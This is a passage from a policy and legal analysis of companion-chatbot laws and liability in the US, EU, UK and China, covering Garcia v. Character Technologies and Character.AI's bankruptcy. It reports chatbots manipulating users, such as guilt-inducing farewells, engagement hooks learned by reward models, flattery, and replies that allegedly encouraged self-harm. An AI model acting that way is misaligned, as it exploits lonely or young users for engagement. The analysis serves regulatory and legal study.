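An operator may provide the twelve features only after determining, by a permitted method, that the user isn't a minor, so someone whose age is unknown gets the same version as a child. Until the attorney general's regulations are in place, an operator can't rely on a ticked box from a user who claims to be 18, but it can accept a user's statement that they are younger. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either doesn't depend on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and it must delete the data afterwards.

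This makes violations unusually easy to find. An investigator in New York could open a new account, skip the age check, say goodbye and read the reply. An audit like the one De Freitas and colleagues ran would produce direct evidence of violations without involving any children.

New York's law also partly fixes a weakness in OpenAI's Model Spec, which lets an operator waive a protection on the user's behalf. Under the law, only the user can lift the protections, by proving their age. But the age check lifts all twelve at once, so an adult who wants a character with opinions and a memory also loses the legal protection against one that tries to make them feel guilty.

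Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order an operator to repay its profits or destroy models trained on unlawfully obtained data. The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each clingy farewell from a chatbot counts separately, a hundred of them could bring penalties of up to $2.5 million. Operators can't use their terms of service to shift this liability onto users, which matters for sites where users write the characters.

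### California's assessments and audits

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law's text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires an operator to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think it human. The operator must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in crisis to a helpline. From July 2027, it must report each year how often it made such referrals. These requirements apply to adult users as well as minors.

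When an operator knew a user was a minor, SB 243 also required it to tell the user they were talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual material. SB 1119 replaces these rules with far more detailed duties. But under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the old rules end on 1 January 2027 and most of the new ones start on 1 July. For those six months, California seems to have few rules specifically about how companion chatbots treat children.

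SB 1119 lets operators either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. An operator that checks ages and excludes children avoids most of the law's requirements. On a phone, the check will mostly rely on an age bracket that the operating system passes to the app. Checking ages in a browser is harder. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators will have to follow regulations the state proposed in May, which accept facial age estimation and identity documents but not self-declaration.

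An operator that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new chatbot or materially changes an old one. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy, and discrimination. The operator must cite the benchmarks and research it consulted, explain why if it used only public benchmarks, and document what it did about each risk. Liao and colleagues' results for ten models would be an obvious source, and they would make it harder to justify choosing Qwen3-32B for a children's companion.

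One assessment can cover a "comparable set" of chatbots. Without that provision, a site with thousands of user-written characters could hardly comply, but the text leaves unclear whether a jealous lover character is comparable to a cheerful friend. Replacing the model is probably a material change, but it is unclear whether rewriting one character's card is too.

The most concrete rules concern the app's settings. Push notifications are off by default for children, a single session can last at most an hour, and the daily limit is two hours. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limits would have substantially reduced use by any children among OpenCharacter's heaviest users, and the notification default would stop Linky from sending children dozens of notifications a day. Noé Campo's "I miss you" emails aren't push notifications, so a prosecutor would have to argue that they suggest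 the child needs to return frequently.

California's rule against discouraging breaks probably covers the "one more thing" line better than any provision in New York's law. California also targets sales pitches that present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

Independent audits start later. The first is due by 1 January 2029, or before release for a product launched after that date, and another is due every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need one until 2032. Chai Research, for example, reports $70 million. The early audits will therefore cover companies like Google and OpenAI, while most specialist companion apps, including those with the worst farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' study, will probably be exempt until then. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit report.

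Prosecutors can seek $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. (The law also allows some private lawsuits.)

Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that California gives a careful company a process to show a regulator, while New York judges the chatbot's output. New York's approach seems better at catching bad conduct, because written policies are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves. It is also harsher on an honest operator, because even the safest model Liao and colleagues tested sometimes misbehaved.

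### How the other states differ

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that existed on 1 September, before New York and California added their newest ones. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in the other nine states start in 2027. JCOTS counts 16 states because it includes every kind of chatbot law.

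All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most add duties towards minors, such as blocking sexual content, offering parental controls, and preventing emotional manipulation or the use of points and rewards to prolong engagement. The details vary considerably between laws.

| State | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|
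| Washington | Operators must stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, adults included |
| Connecticut | No companion for minors if it is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions |
| Colorado | Operators must estimate users' ages; limits on posing as a doctor, dietitian or lawyer |
| Georgia | Operators must estimate ages where the risk of sexual content justifies it |
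| Oregon | Extra help, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts |
| Hawaii | No exemption for business chatbots |
| Rhode Island | No extra duties towards minors |

Connecticut's test could be very strict in practice, because every model that Liao and colleagues tested was capable of some harmful behaviour, and their results make that capability foreseeable.

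Adults get much less protection than minors. They are entitled to know that they are talking to AI and to a referral in a crisis, and in some states to regular reminders that they are talking to AI. New York's 2025 law requires a reminder at the start of a session and at least every three hours. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes several patterns, including states that require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. None of the rules Tobey and colleagues describe would stop a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty about leaving, yet JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors.

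Federal politics helps explain the focus on children. A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety protections, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. According to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, the order had the Commerce Department list burdensome state laws and refer them to a Justice Department task force for possible legal action. In February 2026 the White House also wrote to Utah legislators to oppose their AI transparency bill. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit could deter a state from extending its manipulation rules to adults.

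Congress could override state laws but has done little so far, as Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in late October. By spring 2026, a House committee had approved a package that includes a chatbot bill with disclosure, crisis safeguards and a break after three hours, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. ABA Journal's *State Regulation* reports that a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors had not reached the floor. A single federal standard would be easier for companies to follow than a dozen state laws, but if Congress made it replace stricter state rules, protections would be weaker than under New York's law.

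### Is a model supplier an operator?

OpenAI is clearly an operator when it offers ChatGPT. Its position is different when it only sends text to Tolan.

In New York, an operator is anyone who "provides" a covered companion to a user. Portola does that for Tolan's users. OpenAI supplies Portola, but the law's definition of a covered user excludes anyone acting as an operator, so OpenAI probably has no duties to Portola under it. This may be different for a hobbyist who connects SillyTavern to her own OpenAI account. She isn't running a service for anyone else, and the model arguably gives her ongoing, adaptive responses directly. OpenAI might therefore count as the operator, even though it doesn't see the character card until she sends it.

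California's SB 243 binds whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users, and SB 1119 binds whoever makes the chatbot itself available. Neither fits a bare model well, because a companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship across conversations, which an API model usually can't do until someone adds memory. A court could read "makes available" broadly enough to include model suppliers, but IAPP reads the state laws as regulating the firm that deploys the chatbot, which seems more natural.

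Laws that bind the operator leave each duty with the party that chose the persona. This is sensible for farewells and notifications, but it works less well for failures that come from the model's weights, which an operator using a closed model can't inspect.

### Rules outside the United States

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its power to demand information from Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI about their practices over the previous three months. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that none had robust age checks. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation, and neither tested all its models for safety failures. When a user's message mentioned self-harm, only Character.AI pointed the user towards help. California's SB 243 made a crisis protocol compulsory in January 2026.

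The notices also included questions about training data and fine-tuning, which outsiders generally can't see. After receiving the notices, Character.AI and Nomi worked on age checks, Chai restricted free access and improved its reporting system, and Chub AI blocked or withdrew its service in Australia.

Few children had used Chub AI, the service that left. In a representative eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion, 5% had used Character.AI and 0.4% had used Chub AI. New York's governor cited a much higher American figure, that 72% of teenagers had used a companion, which Gioino (2026) attributes to Common Sense Media in *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*. The samples cover different ages and countries, but the gap is so large that the surveys probably also defined "companion" differently.

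The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws in one respect, because its ban on manipulation protects adults. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

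A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the operator intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because having that effect is enough. Some operators could still dispute the word "purposefully". If a reward model like Chai's learned on its own that hooks keep people talking, the operator could say that nobody chose a manipulative technique. That defence would be weaker once someone had shown the operator its chatbot's farewell messages.

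The harm condition is the bigger obstacle. An extra minute and a half of chat isn't significant harm. Months of heavy spending or isolation might be, but a regulator would have to show that the technique was likely to cause them, and no long randomized trial has tested that. A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, and loneliness alone probably doesn't qualify.

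The EU prohibitions apply to AI systems, which include a companion app, and not to a model as such.

Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, covers search services, sites that publish pornography and services where users encounter each other's content. It probably covers a site where people share characters, but it may not cover a companion chatbot whose operator writes every character, even if the two behave identically. The Act's main duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, so they don't address a character that acts hurt when an adult logs off.

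In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar a service offering emotional companionship from obstructing a user who wants to leave. The service would have to stop when the user asks it to, by button or keyword, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The exit rule is probably the easiest of all these approaches to test, and the "one more thing" line would have broken it.

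### Speech, flattery and a peanut allergy

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording of New York's law raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. The state can answer that it is regulating product design, but nine of the twelve features are defined by what the chatbot outputs. One of the nine is a personal opinion, so a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old which of two novels it prefers would break the law. That rule looks like one of the hardest to defend in court. California's limits on session length and notifications seem safer, since they don't depend on what the chatbot outputs. If a court struck down one provision of either state's law, most of that law would survive, because each has a clause that preserves the rest.

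The law's vagueness is a problem. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa relays the Forum's example of a chatbot that says it is proud of a child who has just confided in it. A regulator might see that as healthy support or as forbidden flattery. The Forum also notes that it is unclear under the law whether one unexpected reply is enough for a violation.

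Regulations could fix much of this. New York's attorney general can make rules and could publish definitions, with examples, as narrow as those De Freitas and colleagues used for farewells. Operators would then know that "please don't go" is forbidden but "well done on finishing your essay" is allowed.

The memory rule may do some harm. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The rule may prevent the chatbot from using what the child said about the allergy. California avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety.

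A more serious case is a teenager who tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide and returns on Tuesday sounding cheerful. Read literally, New York's rule forbids the chatbot from considering Monday's conversation. Oregon, by contrast, requires additional intervention for users who keep expressing such thoughts. New York's sponsors presumably wanted to stop companion chatbots from exploiting what users confide, and the rule could still do that with an exception for safety.

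Age checks are the main burden on adults. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill applied its age-check rule to everybody, even though its child-specific duties depended on knowing that a user was a minor. The final text has the same structure. An adult who refuses to prove their age gets a chatbot with no personal memory from earlier sessions, no opinions and no human character, which makes a companion chatbot a very different product. The Council also warned that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew these tools.

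New York's rules on deletion and anonymous checks reduce the privacy risk, but only if operators follow them. A narrower list of features would reduce the number of adults who need to be checked. Many people would happily use a chatbot that never acts sulky, more than would accept one that can't remember their name.

The California Assembly's analysis of SB 1119's companion bill records the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill imposes disproportionate costs on startups. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego, argued that the bill didn't go far enough. Exempting small firms from audits until 2032 partly addresses the complaint about costs, but it leaves many of the riskier products unaudited.

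### Reaching a one-person site abroad

New York's attorney general can sue anyone "within or outside the state" whose chatbot is used there. California's SB 243 also applies wherever the operator is located, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. On paper, both states' laws therefore apply to Noé Campo in Paris if New Yorkers or Californians use Seewa AI.

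His site earned roughly $100 a month, so one New York violation could cost him about 20 years' revenue. But to collect the penalty, the state would have to notice the site, identify its owner, win a judgment and get a French court to enforce it. Few prosecutors would put that much effort into a service with 400 users when hundreds of others are available.

The EU has jurisdiction over Campo but could fine him very little. The AI Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, and the lower figure applies to small businesses. On $1,200 a year, that is about $84. An order to stop offering the product would matter far more to him.

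A small operator that responds to a law may block users in the place that passed it, as Chub AI did in Australia. The block protects some children there, although a determined teenager can usually get round it, and it does nothing for users elsewhere. Regulators could do more by sending a public decision to the app store or payment firm that the operator depends on. New York's planned complaints website could help regulators choose which sites to pursue.

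Larger companies are much easier to reach. Chai Research and Replika have staff, revenue and apps in the app stores, and one well-publicized case against either would get the attention of their competitors.

### From Tolan to the home computer

These laws cover Tolan fully, and the biggest effect would be on its design. For a New York user who hasn't proved their age, Portola would have to stop the character from remembering the user's life or claiming to have feelings. OpenAI can also impose conditions on Portola, but it has no rule that specific.

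The laws add the most protection in the second deployment, an app that runs open-weight models on its own servers, because model licences rarely cover manipulation and app stores mostly check content. State law applies to the persona, the memory and the notifications together, and the operator usually has a business to protect, which gives it a reason to comply. But most of the rules against manipulation protect only users under 18.

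On a website where users attach their own model, it is unclear who the operator is. The site's owner can claim to supply only software and characters, while the company running the model can claim to supply only text. The owner's claim gets weaker the more the site does. If the site assembles the prompt, stores the memories and sends the reminders, it provides most of what makes the chatbot a companion. No court has yet had to decide this question under New York's new law, and a legislature could settle it in advance by stating which of the two must check the user's age.

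Someone who runs an altered model at home provides a companion to nobody else, so there is no operator for these laws to bind and no company that could check whether the user is a minor. The EU's AI Act also exempts individuals from the duties of a deployer when their use is purely personal.

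## Liability: who pays when a persona causes harm

Penalties under New York's law go to the state. Users injured by a chatbot, or their families, usually have to sue for compensation. They then have to prove which company was responsible, and this is difficult when one firm trained the model and another wrote the character.

### What a claimant has to prove

In an American negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to take it, and that the failure caused damage. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show a defect instead of carelessness, so even a careful company can lose. The defect can be a flawed design or a missing warning.

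Courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Liao and colleagues' test of ten models could help a claimant here, because an operator that chose one of the worst performers would have to explain why it didn't use a safer one.

Causation is harder to prove, because many heavy users of companion chatbots were already lonely or depressed. In cases about drugs and chemicals, some American courts look for evidence that the product at least doubled the risk of injury. If a product multiplies the risk by r, it accounts for (r − 1)/r of the injuries among its users, which is more than half only if r is above 2. Nobody seems to have measured r for a companion chatbot, so claimants have to rely on logs of individual conversations, which can be strong evidence because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote before the injury.

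Liability is mainly a remedy for rare catastrophes, and much of what an engagement-maximizing persona does wouldn't count as damage. For example, courts are unlikely to award compensation because a chatbot delayed a user's goodbye.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In its *Order* (2025), the court refused most of that request, treating Garcia's allegations as true, as a court must at that stage.

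According to those allegations, Sewell talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of them. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In his last conversation, he asked the character what it would say if he came home to it right then, and it encouraged him to.

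Garcia's claims included negligence, product liability, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The court dismissed only the emotional distress claim, because Florida typically requires offensive physical contact and the company hadn't directed its conduct at Garcia herself.

Garcia's claim that the company owed Sewell a duty faced a serious obstacle. Florida law doesn't ordinarily make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital might. The court relied on a broader principle that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app, and the court found that sufficient.

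Character Technologies also argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. The court distinguished the app's design from the ideas and expressions in it. It cited a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver could sue over an app that had allegedly distracted the driver. The court treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from design choices, such as not confirming users' ages and programming the characters with human mannerisms.

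Under this test, instructing a chatbot to sound hurt at every farewell looks like a design choice, and so does using a reward model to pick the most engaging reply. A single sad speech by one character looks more like expression. A claimant would therefore do better to challenge the system that produces clingy replies than to challenge any particular reply.

The company's other main defence was that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the characters write. The court let it raise that right, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. It drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's choice about what to express from an AI system that makes the choice itself. Under this reasoning, a manipulative line that an operator wrote might, oddly, get more protection than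 one the model generated.

In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the court's analysis cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* finds "a mountain of case-law precedent" for the company's argument that courts dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech, even when a minor has died. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that the tragic facts and the novelty of the technology flummoxed the judge. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and another court could well disagree with it.

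The parties agreed to settle, so nobody will find out how the case would have ended. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that they told the court of the agreement on 7 January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the settlement covered the founders and Google as well as the company, and the defendants also settled four other cases. Dawn reported that the terms were undisclosed.

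### Google as a supplier

Google didn't run Character.AI, so the claims against it come closest to testing whether a model developer could be liable for someone else's chatbot. The court applied the rule for component parts, under which a maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the finished product and that combination made the product defective and harmful.

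Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI had originated at Google. The court said it wouldn't be enough if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing infrastructure. The court held that this, if true, was substantial participation. It contrasted this with an earlier case, in which designing car seats in collaboration with the carmaker Saturn didn't count as substantial participation.

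The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services don't count as substantial help. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of its models, and to cloud services tailored to Character Technologies. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

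The knowledge requirement gives suppliers a reason not to look for problems. A developer that tests its model with hundreds of personas and monitors how operators use it will learn about problems that a claimant can later use against it. A developer that doesn't look may be safer from this claim, though not from a claim that its model was defective. Legislators could weaken this incentive by giving some legal protection to developers that test, publish the results and act on them.

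### When the operator wrote the persona

No American court appears to have ruled on a harmful persona that one company put on an unrelated company's model. In Garcia, Character Technologies both operated the app and trained the model. Users had written many of the app's characters, but the plaintiff alleged that these still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. A court that accepted this might give little weight to who wrote the character.

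Lawsuits over jaw implants suggest how model developers would defend themselves. Vitek, a Texas company, made the implants partly from DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke apart inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. Several federal appeals courts sided with DuPont because Teflon was safe in many other uses, DuPont hadn't designed the implants, and it had warned Vitek that it didn't make Teflon for medical use.

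A language model also has many harmless uses, but it is much less passive than Teflon because it writes the sentence that does the harm. A developer that serves the model through an API can also monitor the conversation and cut off the operator, whereas DuPont could not monitor or stop the use of its Teflon once it was in a patient's jaw. The analogy fits open-weight models better, because their developers also lose control once they release the weights.

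Liability also depends on what the operator changed. A manufacturer generally isn't liable for a defect that someone else introduced by substantially altering the product, but this defence is weaker if the alteration was foreseeable. OpenAI would struggle to argue that personas are unforeseeable, because its Model Spec gives operators broad latitude to write them. If a model encourages suicide while playing an ordinary friendly companion, a claimant could plausibly argue that the model itself is defective. If the operator told the character to isolate users from their friends, most of the blame should fall on the operator, although the claimant could still argue that the model should have refused.

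Contracts can move the cost between the two companies through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, customers had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications. OpenAI's promise to its customers was narrower and covered claims that its services infringed intellectual property. Under terms like these, a company such as Portola would pay for its own mistakes and possibly for OpenAI's share of the losses.

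An injured user hasn't signed that contract and can still sue OpenAI. The indemnity then covers OpenAI only up to what the operator can pay, so OpenAI has some reason to care whether its customers are solvent. Open-weight licences such as MIT disclaim all liability, but the disclaimer also doesn't bind a user who never accepted the licence.

| Deployment | Most likely defendant | Claim against the model developer | Main difficulty for the claimant |
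|---|---|---|---|
| App calling a closed model | The operator | Plausible if the model fails under an ordinary persona, or the developer knew about the harm | Showing whether the model or the persona was at fault |
| Store app running open weights | The operator | Weaker, especially after retraining | Finding out which model the app used, and getting paid |
| Site where users attach a model | The site's owner, or the company running the model | Plausible if it also runs the model | Each company can blame the other, or the user |
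| Altered model at home | Perhaps whoever altered and shared the weights | Very weak | The user chose the model and wrote the character |

Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for material their users supply, also complicates the third row. A site that only displays user-written character cards could probably rely on the law, but one that assembles the prompts and generates the replies would have a much weaker argument.

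### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

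The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that the company faces dozens of private suits. The lawsuits follow Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), so the states have reason to think such cases can succeed.

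These are consumer protection cases, and a central claim is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. This can be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because the state can compare what the company told the public with what it knew. Because the claim depends on OpenAI's own statements, the cases offer little guidance on third-party personas. OpenAI advertises ChatGPT, but it makes no promises to Tolan's users about how their character will behave. A state that objected to Tolan would naturally start with what Portola had told the public.

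Lawsuits over broken safety promises could discourage companies from making them, since a published promise that a model won't manipulate anyone can become evidence of deception if the model does. OpenAI already limits some of its promises to its own products. But published commitments would be worth very little if regulators ignored broken ones, so regulators should probably punish misleading claims about safety but not honest reports of failures.

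### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products placed on the market after that date. It explicitly covers software, whether downloaded or used over the internet, so European claimants won't have to argue that a companion app is a product.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link but, as in American strict liability, does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of the group it is meant for. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, but not wasted time, ordinary sadness or money spent on subscriptions.

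If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. For companion apps, this evidence could include system prompts, retention experiments and the identity of the model, which outsiders rarely see. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

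The operator would normally be liable as the manufacturer of the app. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the operator, and the claimant can recover the full amount from either. But a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. As a component maker, OpenAI could use that defence if an operator had instructed its character to manipulate people. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer itself.

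Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a free tool for chatting with characters and a company builds it into a paid app, the company is liable for the result and the hobbyist isn't. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a large developer that gives away its weights and sells access to the same model, because publishing the weights may well be part of its business. A court would also have to decide whether a model counts as open source if its developer hasn't released the training data.

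### Character.AI runs out of money

A good legal claim is worth little if the defendant can't pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company also cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", so the lawsuits were one cause of the bankruptcy but not the only one.

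A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. The company's money goes first to lenders with collateral and to the costs of the bankruptcy. People with injury claims usually share what remains with the other unsecured creditors.

In early December an auction produced two winning bids. A company called Smirks and Pangs offered over $32 million, partly in cash, for the app, the brand and the AI models, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to some of the technology. Both sales needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

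The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million and reports that the deal covers 21 million user accounts. Even if Disney pays its whole $20 million in cash, the two bids would raise $44.7 million, less than the reported debt. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) reports that the buyer is a shell company formed in November and owned by an investment fund.

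Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company sought to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the court agrees, someone harmed by a character in 2025 would generally have to claim from the old company's remaining money, even though the new owner would have the models and the characters. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy for this reason.

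One argument for allowing such sales is that a buyer that inherited every lawsuit might offer nothing, leaving the injured with even less. Another is that the new owner would be responsible for what the platform's characters do from then on. (Character.AI says under-18s' accounts won't transfer.) But liability deters a company only if it expects to be around to pay, and a start-up short of money may reasonably expect not to be.

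Smaller operators are even less likely to pay. Few lawyers would take a case against a one-person site like Noé Campo's Seewa AI for a share of the damages.

### Insurance and solvent suppliers

One remedy is to make operators carry insurance, as drivers must in most countries. The insurer would pay the injured person if the operator couldn't, and could charge less for a safer model or an app that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye. Underwriters could audit the app's replies to those goodbyes.

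The premium might be high relative to what small sites earn. Suppose each year one user in five million suffers an injury for which a court awards $10 million. The expected cost is $2 per user per year, before the insurer's expenses. Seewa AI, with nearly 400 users, earns about $3 per user per year, so insurance on those terms would take most of its revenue. One could see this as an unfair burden or as evidence that the product doesn't cover the cost of its risks. Nobody knows the true injury rate, which is one reason insurers find such products hard to price.

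In late 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, and standard wording for excluding claims about generative AI became available in January 2026. Liability policies also commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended or expected. An insurer might therefore refuse to pay if an operator deliberately wrote a persona to make lonely people dependent, even though this is when victims most need a defendant who can pay.

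The other remedy is to hold suppliers responsible. Google was among the defendants who settled with Garcia, and it could afford to pay. If the model's supplier had to pay whenever the operator couldn't, victims would be well protected and API companies would have a strong reason to vet their customers. They could require proof of insurance before letting a companion app go live.

But suppliers might refuse to serve small operators. After the Teflon cases, some companies stopped selling materials to implant makers, and in 1998 Congress passed a law shielding such suppliers from many lawsuits. Model developers could similarly stop serving companion apps, including well-run ones, and operators would move to open-weight models. Making open-weight developers pay would be harder to justify, since they can't monitor or insure against thousands of unknown operators.

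A narrower rule seems better. The supplier would pay the operator's share only if it served the model itself and either knew about the harmful conduct or had skipped reasonable checks. This rule wouldn't help someone harmed by an insolvent operator running its own copy of an open model. The EU directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. A small levy on companion subscriptions could fund one.

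### A statutory duty of care

Garcia had to persuade a judge that Character Technologies owed her son any duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes that Congress settle the question by statute. Chatbot developers and deployers would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for children's safety and publish the results.

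The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that voluntary commitments are too easy to withdraw and that companies have strong incentives to raise engagement. It also cites the non-profit Common Sense Media, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. If a large company with published safeguards can fail that test, a smaller operator without any probably would too. A general duty would also cover tactics that a list of banned features misses, such as the "one more thing" farewell.

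Opponents of a new law can answer that courts are managing without one. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from the Florida ruling that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. This seems optimistic, because the case ended in a confidential settlement and left the main questions unanswered.

A better objection is that companies can't tell in advance what reasonable care requires. A cautious operator might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with teenagers at all, including those who would have accepted help. Big companies can afford lawyers and test teams, while small ones may have to guess. Companies would also raise the First Amendment arguments from Garcia again, especially if the duty made them liable for what a chatbot expresses rather than how they built it.

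Congress could partly answer this objection by listing some precautions that count as reasonable, such as choosing a model that has passed an independent companion test and checking every few months how the chatbot handles goodbyes. A company that took these precautions would have a defence unless it knew of a specific danger. The list would need regular updates, and some companies would do only what was on it.

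A duty that covers both developers and deployers also has to divide responsibility between them. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system. For a companion app, Congress could also borrow the split that Deng and colleagues proposed for testing, so that each company answers for the part it controls. Neither proposal would ensure that an operator could pay damages, so a duty of care for small operators would need compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.
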